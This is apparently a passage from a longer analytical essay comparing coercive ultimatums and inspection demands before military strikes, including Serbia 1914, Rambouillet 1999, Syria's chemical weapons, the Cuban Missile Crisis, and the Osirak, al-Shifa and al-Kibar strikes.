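On 7 July 1914, according to Manfried Rauchensteiner's *The First World War*, Austria-Hungary's ministers agreed to word their demands so that Serbia would have to reject them, which would open the way to a military solution. The note was essentially ready by 12 July, but officials held it back until the French president had left St Petersburg, where he was visiting Russia, Serbia's main protector. They delivered it at 6 p.m. on 23 July. *The First World War* recounts that Serbia had 48 hours to accept in full. Vienna threatened to break off diplomatic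 relations if Serbia refused, though its ministers intended war.

Two of the ten demands would have brought foreign officials into Serbia. Point 5 called for Austro-Hungarian representatives to help suppress the movement against the empire, and point 6 for its delegates to take part in the inquiry into the murder. Translators differ on point 6. The delegates join "the investigation" in Milestone Documents' *Austro-Hungarian Ultimatum to Serbia and the Serbian Reply*, but "the proceedings" in Project Rastko's version. Austria-Hungary later complained that it had wanted a role only in police work and that Serbia had answered as if the demand were for a role in court. If the deadline had been longer than 48 hours, the two governments could have cleared this up.

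Serbia's reply of 25 July accepted most of the demands, some with reservations. On point 5 it offered whatever cooperation international law and its own criminal procedure allowed. It refused to let foreign officials take part in the inquiry, saying this would violate its constitution, but offered to share findings in particular cases. It also proposed referring any remaining dispute to the international tribunal at The Hague or to the great powers. The Austro-Hungarian envoy left Belgrade about half an hour after receiving the reply, and his government declared war on 28 July. That morning Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany, Austria-Hungary's ally, read the reply and wrote that every reason for war had disappeared.

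Dragutin Dimitrijević, the head of Serbia's military intelligence, had helped to organise the plot, and a competent inquiry might have led to him. But an innocent government would probably have refused as well. LibreTexts' *The July Crisis* relates that Russian ministers in St Petersburg on 24 July judged the demands wholly unacceptable to a sovereign state. Serbia's refusal was therefore weak evidence of guilt, even though the suspicion was partly right.

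Christopher Clark partly defends Austria-Hungary's 1914 ultimatum to Serbia in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012). He argues that Serbia's reply conceded less than it seemed to, and that the Austrian terms were milder than those NATO put to Yugoslavia at Rambouillet.

### Rambouillet, 1999

In October 1998, under threat of NATO bombing, the Yugoslav president Slobodan Milošević agreed to reduce his forces in Kosovo and admit unarmed international observers. Fighting between Serbian forces and Albanian insurgents soon resumed. On 30 January 1999 NATO authorised its secretary general to order air strikes, and a week later the United States, Russia and four European powers brought both sides to talks at Rambouillet, near Paris.

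The draft agreement kept Kosovo inside Yugoslavia but gave it self-government, with a NATO-led force to keep order. After three years an international meeting would settle its future, taking the will of its people into account. The Kosovo Albanians signed on 18 March. Yugoslavia refused, and NATO began bombing on 24 March.

Those who think the allies wanted a refusal point to an annex that would have given NATO troops free passage through all of Yugoslavia and immunity from its courts. Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, called the text "a provocation, an excuse to start bombing". Lord Gilbert, a British defence minister during the war, told a parliamentary committee in 2000 that the terms were deliberately intolerable.

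Defenders of the talks reply that the annex followed a standard pattern. Yugoslavia had granted NATO transit rights in 1995 for the peacekeeping operation in Bosnia. They say that at Rambouillet it objected to any NATO force in Kosovo and did not try to bargain over the annex. They also note that the allies pressed the Albanians hard to sign, but this fits either reading, because NATO could hardly bomb Yugoslavia for rejecting a plan that the Albanians had rejected too.

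In June 1999, after 78 days of bombing, Milošević accepted a NATO-led force in Kosovo under a United Nations mandate, with no right to move through the rest of the country. His acceptance is weak evidence for critics' inference that he might have taken those terms in March, because by June he had suffered the bombing and lost hope of Russian help.

The case for a deliberate pretext is weaker here than in 1914, because no record has emerged of ministers agreeing to make the terms unacceptable, and Gilbert was giving his own opinion. The House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee (2000) called the annex a serious blunder, which implies carelessness. The allies may have cared more about getting the Albanians to sign than about making it easy for Yugoslavia to sign.

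### Syria, 2013

On 21 August 2013 rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. The United States blamed the government of Bashar al-Assad, and President Obama asked Congress to authorise strikes. On 9 September a reporter asked John Kerry, the US secretary of state, whether Assad could do anything to avoid an attack. Kerry said that Assad could hand over all his chemical weapons within a week, but that he wasn't about to, and that "it can't be done, obviously".

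The State Department described this as a rhetorical point. Within hours, however, Russia proposed putting the weapons under international control, which Obama and President Putin had already discussed. Syria welcomed the proposal, and Obama asked Congress to postpone its vote. On 14 September the United States and Russia replaced Kerry's impossible one-week deadline with a timetable that gave Syria one week to declare its weapons and allowed until mid-2014 for their removal or destruction. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the treaty, took charge of verification with help from the United Nations.

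Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and the precursors used to make them. It disabled its declared production equipment by the end of October 2013, a day ahead of schedule. It missed deadlines in December and February for removing the chemicals, and the last declared stocks left the country on 23 June 2014. Few air strikes could have destroyed as much, and bombing the stores might have released the chemicals.

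But the declaration was incomplete. OPCW specialists found traces of agents that Syria had not declared, and Syria amended its account repeatedly. By late 2024 the agency had raised 26 issues about the declaration and resolved only seven. In April 2017 a sarin attack killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun. Three days later the United States struck the airbase it said the attack had come from. In October 2017 a joint OPCW–UN investigation held the Syrian government responsible, partly because impurities in the sarin matched chemicals from Syria's stockpile.

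Assad fell in December 2024. Israel bombed suspected chemical weapons sites within days, and the OPCW's director-general warned that such strikes could spread contamination and destroy evidence. The new government invited the agency in. During 2025 the agency's teams visited declared and suspected sites, took samples and gathered documents. They gained this access only because the government that had written the declaration was gone. The agency put the number of suspected locations at more than 100, far more than Assad's government declared. These are places to check, some of them based on tips from outsiders, so the count does not show how many weapons remained.

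### Telling a test from a pretext

An ultimatum is a test if the target's answer can still prevent the attack. The ultimatum's terms, like those of other demands, are some evidence of whether the answer can prevent it.

| | Serbia, 1914 | Yugoslavia, 1999 | Syria, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible terms | Most, but not foreign officials in the inquiry | Disputed | Yes, once the week became nine months |
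| Time allowed | 48 hours | About six weeks | Staged dates to mid-2014 |
| Judge of compliance | Austria-Hungary | NATO governments | OPCW |
| Reward | None beyond peace | No bombing; Kosovo stays in Yugoslavia for now | No strike; Assad stays in power |
| Did the threat lapse? | No, despite large concessions | Yugoslavia never accepted | Yes, until later chemical attacks |

Some features of an ultimatum are better evidence than others of whether the government issuing it wants a settlement. A short deadline is poor evidence of bad faith, since an honest government may set one when the weapon is easy to move. Harsh terms are somewhat better evidence, though a government bargaining in earnest may also ask for too much. Agreeing to a neutral judge is stronger evidence of good faith, because a government that wanted a war would be giving someone else the power to prevent it. The best evidence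 is often how the government responds when the target offers most of what it asked for. Austria-Hungary's envoy left Belgrade in 1914 after Serbia accepted most of the ultimatum's demands. In 2013, President Obama asked Congress to postpone its vote on striking Syria after Syria accepted a proposal to give up its chemical weapons.

Pauly's argument implies that the reward and the lapse of the threat also affect whether the target complies. The sender's record does too, because a target that faces one deadline after another, as Iran did from the United States in 2025 and 2026, learns how seriously to take each one.

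One objection to long deadlines and neutral judges is that they invite stalling. Yugoslavia avoided bombing for several months by making promises in October 1998, and Syria kept part of its program while inspectors wrote to it about gaps in its declaration. A neutral judge may also find a violation that nobody punishes. The Security Council had threatened measures if Syria broke its promises, but imposing them required another vote, and in late 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of the team that had blamed Syria for the Khan Shaykhun attack. In the earlier delay calculation, asking first was worthwhile only if a guilty state had less than about a 22 percent chance of escaping with its program, and a long deadline can raise the chance above that.

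Staged deadlines answer part of the objection. The target can have a day or two to freeze work and let inspectors seal the equipment, and months to dismantle it. If it misses the first date, the government making the threat has lost little time. The judge can also report on a fixed day with whatever it knows by then, so the target gains nothing by prolonging the argument. But staged deadlines work only for what inspectors know about. Syria eventually removed everything on its list but kept items it had never listed.

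## Cuba, 1962: secret reconnaissance, a public demand and inspection at sea

The Soviet Union also kept weapons that nobody had listed when it agreed to take its missiles out of Cuba in October 1962, and the American government learned of them thirty years later. The Americans had found the missiles by aerial photography, and President Kennedy and his advisers then spent a week arguing in secret over whether to demand their removal or bomb them without warning. Kennedy taped many of the meetings of this group, later called the ExComm. *The Presidential Recordings* (Naftali and Zelikow, 2001) contains transcripts, so the arguments for and against making a demand first survive almost word for word.

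### A week of secrecy

On 4 September 1962 Kennedy said publicly that he had no evidence of Soviet ground-to-ground missiles in Cuba, and that "the gravest issues would arise" if there were any. According to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume XI*, a guide to its documents on the crisis, CIA director John McCone predicted on 5 October that the Soviets would put such missiles in Cuba. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, doubted that Moscow would be so brazen. A U-2 spy plane photographed missile sites there on 14 October, and Bundy told Kennedy about them on the morning of the 16th.

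That evening, as Naftali and Zelikow's *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962* shows, intelligence officers estimated that the Soviets had 16 to 24 missiles with a range of about 1,100 miles, all of which might be operational within two weeks. They had found no store of nuclear warheads. By 18 October the photographs also showed launch sites for missiles with twice that range, and the CIA reported that some of the shorter-range missiles were already operational. General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, remarked how much one day's photographs had changed the group's thinking, and wanted the whole island photographed before anyone committed to a plan.

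### Whether to warn before striking

The State Department's first idea was to send the Cuban leader, Fidel Castro, a secret message through a third party. The Americans would tell him what they had seen, suggest that Moscow meant to give him up in exchange for concessions in Berlin, and give him 24 hours to start getting the Soviets out. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, thought there was perhaps one chance in a hundred that Castro would break with Moscow, and warned that he might use the notice to bring up antiaircraft guns. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, objected to any political approach because it "almost stops subsequent military action". By the time talks had failed, he argued, the missiles would be ready to fire and the United States would not dare attack them. On 17 October McCone drew up a list of open questions, beginning with whether to act before warning Khrushchev and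 Castro.

The group argued the question at length on 18 October. Kennedy asked whether a day's notice would let the Soviets move the mobile missiles into the woods. Taylor doubted it, but thought the danger would grow with each extra day. McNamara believed that reconnaissance planes could follow any missile that moved, but could not rule out that crews would use the 24 hours to get missiles ready to fire. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, asked why the Soviets had not already hidden the missiles if it was so easy, and guessed that they wanted them as a basis for negotiation. Soviet records point to poor camouflage and planning as a simpler reason. The National Security Archive (2013), a research institute in Washington, published a report in which the Soviet missile commander, Igor Statsenko, complained of both and said the planners did not know local conditions.

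A counter-threat worried the group more than concealment did. Khrushchev might answer a warning by threatening Berlin, or the American missiles in Turkey and Italy, and Kennedy would then have to attack in the face of an explicit threat. Kennedy thought a leader might accept something already done that he could never agree to in advance, as the West had when Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian revolt in 1956. McCone added that Moscow had not yet claimed the missiles as its own. If a warning led it to do so, an attack on Cuba would become an attack on a declared Soviet base. He also expected Khrushchev to offer talks that the United States could not decently leave. Thompson, who wanted a warning, agreed that talks would almost certainly follow.

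Charles Bohlen, a Soviet specialist who was leaving to become ambassador in Paris, had answered part of this in a note that Rusk read aloud. Bohlen reasoned that if Khrushchev was willing to start a nuclear war over the missiles, he would do it whether the strike came before or after a letter, so a threat in his reply should not deter Washington. The Americans could also learn something from the tone of the reply. McNamara likewise thought the consequences of a strike would be about the same with or without notice, but he feared that Khrushchev would outmaneuver them once they began to talk.

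George Ball, Rusk's deputy, argued on moral grounds that an attack without warning would be "like Pearl Harbor". He called 24 hours' notice indispensable, even if it offered Khrushchev only an illusory way out. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, said that Ball had "a hell of a good point". Others had practical reasons for a warning. McNamara expected a strike to kill at least several hundred Soviet citizens, and a warning might give Moscow time to get them out. Thompson noted that Khrushchev would have to show the letter to his colleagues, some of whom might restrain him.

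Douglas Dillon, the treasury secretary, saw no value in any answer from Khrushchev, who could promise to remove the missiles and then do the opposite. Rusk replied that they could check the answer, which was a fair point, since the planes that had found the sites could also see whether crews were dismantling them. Dillon would give notice only for the sake of allies and history, and the attack would go ahead whatever Khrushchev said, which would have made the warning a pretext. Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's adviser and speechwriter, wanted the letter to define a satisfactory answer as an immediate start on dismantling.

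None of them needed the demand to find out whether the missiles were there. They disagreed about whether it could get the missiles removed and how it would affect the chances of a successful strike. Kennedy considered a compromise of announcing the discovery one afternoon and bombing the next morning. That would have given up surprise while leaving Khrushchev only one night to respond.

### The meeting with Gromyko

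The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, visited the White House at five o'clock the same day. Rusk had suggested reading him the September warning to see whether he would lie. Taylor thought a denial would be useful against Khrushchev later. Gromyko read from a prepared text that defended Soviet arms for Cuba and did not mention the missiles. According to the JFK Library, Kennedy read out his warning without revealing that he knew about them.

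This was at most a veiled clarification request, and it could not change Kennedy's view of the facts. It gave him a record of Soviet deceit to show allies and kept the secret, but it also misled Moscow. In a telegram about his talk with Rusk that day, Gromyko reported that the United States had no intention of sending its own forces into Cuba and took the build-up to be defensive. A franker conversation might have given Soviet leaders four more days to find a quiet way out or to prepare.

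### The public demand and the private warning

By the end of the meeting on 18 October, McNamara, Thompson and Robert Kennedy were leaning toward a blockade without an immediate strike. It would kill no Russians at first, and bombing would still be possible later. Its weakness, as Robert Kennedy recognized, was that the Soviets already had what they needed on the island and could keep building. On 20 October the president chose the blockade, which his lawyers preferred to call a quarantine, but also ordered preparations for an air strike.

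American officials delivered a letter to the Soviet government at 6 p.m. on 22 October, one hour before Kennedy spoke on television. He demanded that Khrushchev remove the missiles, called for United Nations observers to supervise their removal, and announced that the navy would stop ships carrying offensive weapons. He set no deadline. Soviet ships carrying more missiles turned back, but work on the missiles already in Cuba continued, as Robert Kennedy had feared. Statsenko reported that on 27 October his division could have fired from all 24 of its launchers.

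The United States set its deadline privately that evening, after a Soviet missile crew had shot down a U-2 over Cuba, killing the pilot, and Khrushchev had just added the removal of American missiles from Turkey to his terms. President Kennedy wrote back offering to lift the quarantine and promise not to invade Cuba if the Soviets removed their weapons under proper verification. Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that time was running out. If the Soviet Union did not remove the missiles, he said, the United States would, and both Americans and Russians would die. He wanted a commitment by the next day.

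Dobrynin asked about the missiles in Turkey. Robert Kennedy said there could be no deal, because NATO would not act under threat, but that the missiles would be gone in four or five months. He later crossed this passage out of his written report to Rusk. Khrushchev accepted on 28 October. Because the promise about Turkey stayed secret, many people thought the threat alone had persuaded him. A Pentagon study of the crisis, written without knowledge of the exchange, drew the wrong conclusions, according to the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @60* (2022).

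McNamara's prediction that talking would rule out a strike is hard to judge from this outcome. The threat of a strike still had influence when all 24 launchers were ready, but Kennedy never had to decide whether to carry it out.

### Counting missiles at sea

Castro, whom neither side had consulted, refused to let United Nations inspectors into Cuba, and the Soviets could not get him to agree. The State Department describes a deadlock in which he would not allow inspection without an American promise not to invade, and Washington would not give a formal promise without inspection.

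On 4 November Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet negotiator in New York, proposed a substitute: the Americans could verify all 42 missiles on the ships taking them home. American warships drew alongside, Soviet crews pulled back the covers, and the Americans photographed the missiles on deck. Kuznetsov said on 8 November that all 42 had left. Meanwhile, low-flying planes watched the launch sites in Cuba, despite Castro's threats to shoot them down.

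Inspection at sea provided good evidence that 42 missiles had left Cuba, but much weaker evidence that there had been only 42. The Soviets had supplied that number, whereas American analysts in October had assumed one spare missile for each launcher, which implied 48 missiles for 24 launchers. Inspecting ships could not resolve the difference, and in mid-November Kennedy was still worried about unconfirmed reports of weapons in caves. The Soviet figure was consistent with the 36 warheads now known from the archives, because the other six missiles were for training.

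The two governments also disagreed about what Khrushchev had promised. He had agreed to withdraw the arms that Kennedy "described as offensive", and Kennedy now said these included Il-28 bombers, which could carry nuclear bombs. Khrushchev called this a new demand. On 12 November he gave his word that the bombers would leave, "not now but later", and two days later he said 30 days was too short. American officials prepared to threaten a tighter quarantine. On 20 November Khrushchev agreed to remove the bombers within a month, with the same checks at sea, and Kennedy lifted the quarantine. The next day Kennedy dropped the demand for inspection on the ground. The negotiators never agreed on a formal settlement, and Kennedy's promise not to invade remained informal and conditional.

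### What the photographs missed

When Kennedy lifted the quarantine, 98 Soviet nuclear warheads for short-range weapons were still in Cuba, and American intelligence did not know about them. The National Security Archive reconstructed the warheads' numbers and movements from Soviet military reports and cables.

| Weapon | Warheads | Movements |
|---|---|---|
| R-12 medium-range missiles | 36 | Arrived 4 October; probably left in early November |
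| R-14 intermediate-range missiles | 24 | Arrived 25 October; never left the ship |
| FKR cruise missiles (range 111 miles) | 80 | Left 1 December |
| Luna short-range rockets | 12 | Left 1 December |
| Bombs for Il-28 aircraft | 6 | Left 1 December |

Soviet submarines had already carried four nuclear torpedoes home. The 98 tactical warheads left the port of Mariel on the cargo ship *Arkhangelsk*, and the Americans did not know what it was carrying.

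American planners assumed that the R-12s had warheads but never located the bunkers that held them. Analysts had photographs of the Lunas by 25 October. These launchers could fire conventional or nuclear rockets, and the analysts discounted the nuclear possibility. They also mistook the FKRs for a coastal defense missile with a conventional warhead. Better pictures would not necessarily have corrected these errors, because the analysts had seen the launchers and misjudged what they were for.

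Kuznetsov had told the Americans on 6 November that any nuclear weapons in Cuba would leave with the missiles. At the time, this was false for the tactical warheads. The Soviet defense minister telegraphed his commander in Cuba at about that time that they would probably stay, and a week later Anastas Mikoyan, Khrushchev's envoy in Havana, was still promising Castro that Cuba would eventually receive all the remaining weapons. Mikoyan changed his mind because Castro frightened him. Castro had ordered his gunners to fire on American planes, and had told his representative at the United Nations that Cuba possessed tactical nuclear weapons and should keep them. On 22 November Mikoyan told Castro that an "unpublished law", which Mikoyan had most likely invented, forbade the transfer of these weapons.

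Inspectors on the ground might not have found the warheads either. Mikoyan assured Castro that it would be practically impossible for them to do so. He was trying to calm an angry ally, so his opinion should carry somewhat less weight, but inspectors would have needed to know which bunkers to visit, and American intelligence could not have told them.

### What an air strike would have met

The Joint Chiefs had five plans on 18 October, ranging from 52 sorties against missile and nuclear storage sites to 2,002 as a prelude to invasion. Even the smallest plan included targets that nobody had found. Taylor told Kennedy that the air force could never guarantee that it would destroy everything. McNamara stressed that every plan assumed an enemy without operational nuclear weapons, and that the plans would have to change if there was any possibility of such weapons. By then, the R-12 warheads had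 been in Cuba for two weeks.

The crew of a surviving R-12 would probably have needed codes from Moscow to fire it. Soviet commanders could use the tactical weapons without a code, but whether they had permission is disputed. In September, the defense ministry drafted an order allowing local commanders to use them against an invasion if they lost contact with Moscow, but the minister never signed it. General Anatoly Gribkov, who helped plan the deployment, said in 1992 that commanders had received the same instruction orally. The National Security Archive's editors conclude that Soviet forces would in all likelihood have used the weapons against an American landing.

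Bombing alone might not have provoked that, but McNamara and Taylor expected bombing to lead to invasion, with American troops ready to land seven to ten days after the first strike. If that strike had come on 22 October, they would have landed between 29 October and 1 November. Almost 43,000 Soviet troops were on the island, and in the actual crisis they finished unloading tactical warheads on the night of 28 October. An American attack might have interrupted the unloading, but it could also have cut the Soviet commanders off from Moscow, which was the situation the draft order described.

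The delay that came with the public demand therefore made a strike more dangerous, because the Soviets used it to finish their launchers and bring more warheads ashore. It also gave Moscow time to tighten its control over the nuclear weapons. On 22 October the Soviet defense minister ordered his forces to prepare for an invasion but excluded the nuclear weapons, and on the 27th he forbade their use without an order from Moscow. A strike on the 20th, the earliest date McNamara thought possible, would have come before either order.

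## Osirak, al-Shifa and al-Kibar: strikes without a prior demand for inspection

In 1962 McNamara feared that the United States would never strike once it began to talk. In three later cases the attacker struck without talking to the suspected government at all. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and the United States destroyed a medicine factory in Sudan in 1998. The usual defense of not asking first is that it destroys surprise, but a demand would have given away far more in Syria than in Iraq.

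### Osirak, 1981

Iraq bought the Osirak research reactor from France in 1976. Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states renounce nuclear weapons and accept safeguards, so the IAEA was already inspecting the site at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Iraq could get bomb material from the reactor by taking the highly enriched uranium that France supplied as fuel. It could also pack natural uranium around the core, where neutrons would turn some of it into plutonium, and extract the plutonium in laboratories that Italian companies were equipping.

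Hot Air's *The Osirak attack backfired and so will an attack on Iran* (2012), a repost of an opinion article, argues that inspectors and French technicians would probably have caught any significant diversion at Osirak. Inspectors could count the fuel and check the total against French records. The technicians would have been working beside the open-pool reactor and had a good chance of noticing extra uranium around the core. The article draws on the political scientist Dan Reiter, who found the reactor badly suited to making plutonium. Iraq might have needed until well into the 1990s to make enough for one bomb, and France would probably have cut off the fuel if it had caught Iraq cheating.

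Israel thought these checks inadequate because inspectors came on announced dates and saw only what Iraq declared. Roger Richter, an IAEA inspector who resigned after the raid, told the US Senate that Iraq could clear away the extra uranium before each visit. The agency replied that it would have inspected more often once the reactor was running. More frequent visits would have met Richter's objection but not Israel's larger one, that Iraq could learn what it needed from the French, send them home and leave the NPT on three months' notice. Inspections in 1981 could not have solved this commitment problem because they could not show what Iraq would do years later.

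Israel addressed its demands to Iraq's suppliers, and its diplomats spent years urging France and Italy to cancel their contracts or change the terms. France proposed a less enriched fuel that would have been useless for a bomb, but Iraq insisted on the original kind, and France, which bought a great deal of Iraqi oil, gave way. In April 1979 saboteurs blew up reactor parts awaiting shipment near Toulon, and in June 1980 an Egyptian physicist who worked for Iraq was killed in his Paris hotel room. Most writers blame Israel for both attacks.

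Israeli officials argued that they had to strike before the reactor reached criticality, the point at which it sustains a chain reaction. According to the Modern War Institute at West Point, they feared that bombing it after that point could cause a meltdown. They expected start-up within months. Israel also had an election on 30 June, and Prime Minister Menachem Begin doubted that his opponent would order the raid. On 7 June eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor, killing ten Iraqis and a French technician. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

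Historians still dispute the effect of the Osirak strike. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer concluded from new Iraqi sources that the attack triggered a covert weapons program that had not existed before. Iraq turned to enriching uranium at undeclared sites, and a decade later it was on the threshold of a nuclear weapon. IAEA inspectors visited Tuwaitha throughout the 1980s without discovering the enrichment program. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that strikes can drive a program underground and give the attacker a false sense of security, and Iraq fits that description well.

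Defenders reply that the raid still delayed an Iraqi bomb, and part of Braut-Hegghammer's finding supports them, because the new route was slower and technically harder. Iraq had no bomb when it faced an American-led coalition in 1991. But that war happened because Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait, which Israel could not have counted on. If he had waited a few years, Iraq might have built a bomb first, and people might now blame the raid for it.

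### Al-Shifa, 1998

On 7 August 1998 al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing more than 200 people. Thirteen days later the United States fired cruise missiles at al-Qaeda camps in Afghanistan and at the al-Shifa pharmaceutical plant near Khartoum. American officials said the plant was helping Osama bin Laden, al-Qaeda's leader, obtain the nerve agent VX.

The Los Angeles Times (1998) reported that a senior intelligence official said the decision to strike al-Shifa rested partly on soil that a clandestine agent had collected. Tests on the soil had found Empta, a chemical used to make VX. According to WSWS (1999), a socialist news site, the agent took the sample outside the factory. Even if the test was right, it could not show who had brought the Empta there or whether the plant had made it. Human Rights Watch (1998) said the sample showed only that the chemical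 had been present months before the attack.

The administration struck quickly because it believed bin Laden was planning more attacks and had learned that al-Qaeda leaders would gather at one of the Afghan camps on 20 August. A public demand to Sudan might have warned them. That risk was a good reason to say nothing before that day, but it did not make a strong case for bombing the factory at the same time, since the factory would still have been there in September, when a demand could no longer spoil the attack on the camps. American agents could also have taken a second soil sample at any time without alerting anyone. Washington had no treaty right to a challenge inspection, since Sudan did not join the Chemical Weapons Convention until 1999, but it could have asked for a visit through the United Nations.

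After the strike on al-Shifa, Sudan itself asked for an inspection and called on Washington to publish its evidence. Arab governments circulated a draft Security Council resolution demanding a United Nations investigation. The Mail & Guardian reported that the United States called an investigation unnecessary, saying its intelligence had already proved the case. The Council held consultations but never voted on the draft.

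Sudan's request was some evidence of innocence, though a guilty state risks less by inviting a search of rubble than a search of a working plant. Human Rights Watch proposed a better test, urging Washington to support a search of the factory and use it to extend the inspection to other sites in Sudan. If Sudan had refused to open those sites, its request would have been weaker evidence of innocence.

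The plant's owner, Saleh Idris, hired his own investigators. Thomas Tullius, a chemist at Boston University, had three European laboratories test samples from the ruins for Empta and the substance it breaks down into. According to ZNetwork, a left-wing opinion site, they found nothing to support the American claim. Kroll Associates, a private investigation firm, found no sign of secret activity and no more security than is normal for a chemical plant. Both were working for Idris, and fire and weeks of weather could have removed some traces. WSWS reports that US officials repeatedly refused to let an independent laboratory test the American sample. In 1999 the Treasury released Idris's frozen bank accounts rather than defend the freeze in court. William Cohen, the defense secretary in 1998, still defended the strike in 2004, but the government has never published evidence that would settle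 the matter.

### Al-Kibar, 2007

In early 2007 the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, obtained photographs from inside a windowless building at al-Kibar, in Syria's eastern desert. They showed a reactor that closely resembled the one North Korea uses to make plutonium at Yongbyon. From late March, according to an account that The Washington Institute republished, a small group of Israeli leaders who had each signed a secrecy agreement met most Fridays to discuss the reactor. In April the Mossad's director, Meir Dagan, took the photographs to Washington.

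American officials set up "red teams" to look for another explanation for the al-Kibar site, but the teams could not find a plausible one, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Robert Gates, the defense secretary, recalled that everybody agreed it was a reactor. CIA director Michael Hayden told President Bush that he had high confidence in that judgment but low confidence that the reactor was part of a weapons program. His analysts had found no plant for separating plutonium from spent fuel, no team designing a bomb, and no place where Syria could make the reactor's fuel.

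Accounts differ on how Hayden put this. Arms Control Wonk (2011), a blog on nuclear weapons, quotes the journalist Bob Woodward's report that Hayden stressed his uncertainty to discourage a strike. Ynet's *I was sure if we didn't strike Syria's nuclear reactor, Israel would*, based on an interview with Hayden, reports that he told Bush flatly that the reactor was part of a weapons program. He may have said both, since an analyst can believe something and still lack the evidence to report it with confidence.

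The Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, wanted the United States to destroy the reactor. According to the Middle East Forum, an advocacy group, he thought Syria was less likely to retaliate against the Americans and that Iran would draw the lesson. Most of Israel's general staff preferred to act alone. Among Bush's senior advisers, only Vice President Dick Cheney argued for an American strike. In July Bush told Olmert he had chosen diplomacy. As Bush later described the plan, the United States and its allies would expose the reactor and demand that Syria dismantle it under IAEA supervision. If Syria refused, they would have a public justification for bombing it.

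When Bush refused to act against Syria's reactor in 2007, Olmert replied, "If you're not going to act against the reactor, then we are," as Bush's adviser Elliott Abrams recalled in The Times of Israel's *Olmert struck Syrian nuclear reactor in 2007 immediately after Bush refused*. Syria did not know that anyone had found the reactor, and had put no air defenses around it because they would have drawn attention. A public demand would have let Syria bring in missiles or civilians and drag out talks until the reactor was running. Bombing a running reactor could have contaminated the nearby Euphrates.

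Israel also wanted silence after the attack. Ynet describes an Israeli assessment that President Assad would prefer to keep quiet if nobody boasted about the strike, since admitting to the reactor would mean admitting he had violated his agreement with the IAEA. Exposing the reactor beforehand would have removed that option. Israeli aircraft destroyed it on 6 September 2007. As Israel had predicted, Assad did not retaliate, although he might not have retaliated after a public demand either.

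Olmert suggested to Bush that the missing weapons team might be working inside Syria's secretive military research center, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Book excerpt* from Yaakov Katz's *Shadow Strike*. He argued more broadly that Israel could not tolerate the reactor even without proof of a weapons team, so answering the question that troubled Hayden would not have changed Olmert's decision.

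### What inspectors learned about Syria

The United States told the IAEA about the reactor in April 2008, more than seven months after the raid. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the agency's director general, criticized the delay and the bombing of the site before his inspectors could check the facts. Syria called the site an ordinary military base. It allowed one visit, in June 2008, after it had leveled the ruins and put up a new building. Inspectors still found particles of processed natural uranium that did not match any material Syria had declared. Syria suggested that the particles came from Israeli bombs, but the agency thought this unlikely.

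Syria never let the inspectors return, and the Taipei Times (2010) reported that they were still asking to visit three military sites as well. The Institute for Science and International Security's list of reports, *Syria*, includes two calls in 2010 for a special inspection, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) never demanded one. In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building had "very likely" been a reactor. Its board found Syria in breach of its obligations in June, but the Security Council took no action.

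The deadlock lasted until the end of Assad's rule. The Arms Control Association (2025) reported that inspectors took samples at three locations connected with al-Kibar in 2024, and that particles from one of them pointed to the conversion of uranium ore concentrate into uranium oxide. In June 2025 Syria's new government promised unrestricted access. On 17 July 2026 it told the agency about a hidden store of nuclear material, which inspectors visited in August.

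The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026) reports that excavators had uncovered cooling equipment consistent with a reactor and that the store held about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. Around 55 tonnes of this was in fuel rods, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor*. A Yongbyon-type reactor holds about 50 tonnes, so Syria had at least one full load. The IAEA also confirmed that Syria had made the fuel itself and linked one of the three other locations to "planned reprocessing activities", meaning the separation of plutonium.

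These findings weaken one basis for Hayden's low confidence. His analysts had not found a fuel plant, but one existed. An analyst might have thought a weapons program 80 percent likely and given American intelligence an even chance of spotting its supporting plants. Finding none should then have lowered the estimate only to 67 percent.

Even so, the findings do not prove that Assad had decided to build a bomb. The Hungarian newspaper Népszava reports in *Hetvenhárom tonna urán került elő Szíriában, lezárták az Aszad-korszak atomügyét* that the IAEA did not establish that Syria had a working reprocessing plant or an explosive device. Murphy (2026), in *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says*, reports that Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said the reactor was almost complete and very efficient at making weapons material, but cautioned that the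 old government's intentions "cannot be judged".

The board closed the Syrian file on 9 September 2026. Zappei and Colborne report that Grossi had no instruction to investigate North Korea's role further (*Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete*, 2026). Farrey told the board that Britain was still waiting to learn where the uranium came from (*Syria*, 2026).

### Whether asking would have destroyed surprise

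A demand can reveal that the attacker knows about a site and may be about to strike it. Iraq had declared Osirak and knew that Israel objected to it, so Iraq would have learned little from another demand without a date. An ultimatum with a date would have put its air defenses on alert. At al-Kibar, even a polite request for clarification would have revealed that Israel knew about the reactor, which was undefended because Syria did not know this.

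| | Osirak | Al-Shifa | Al-Kibar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the facility was what the attacker said | Certain, since Iraq had declared the reactor | One soil sample | Photographs from inside |
| Evidence of a weapons program | Disputed | The same soil sample | The reactor's type and secrecy |
| Time before bombing became too dangerous | Months | No such limit | Probably weeks or months |
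| Likely effect of disclosure | Small, unless it included a date | Warning to al-Qaeda; removal of any chemicals | Air defenses, civilians on site, stalling |
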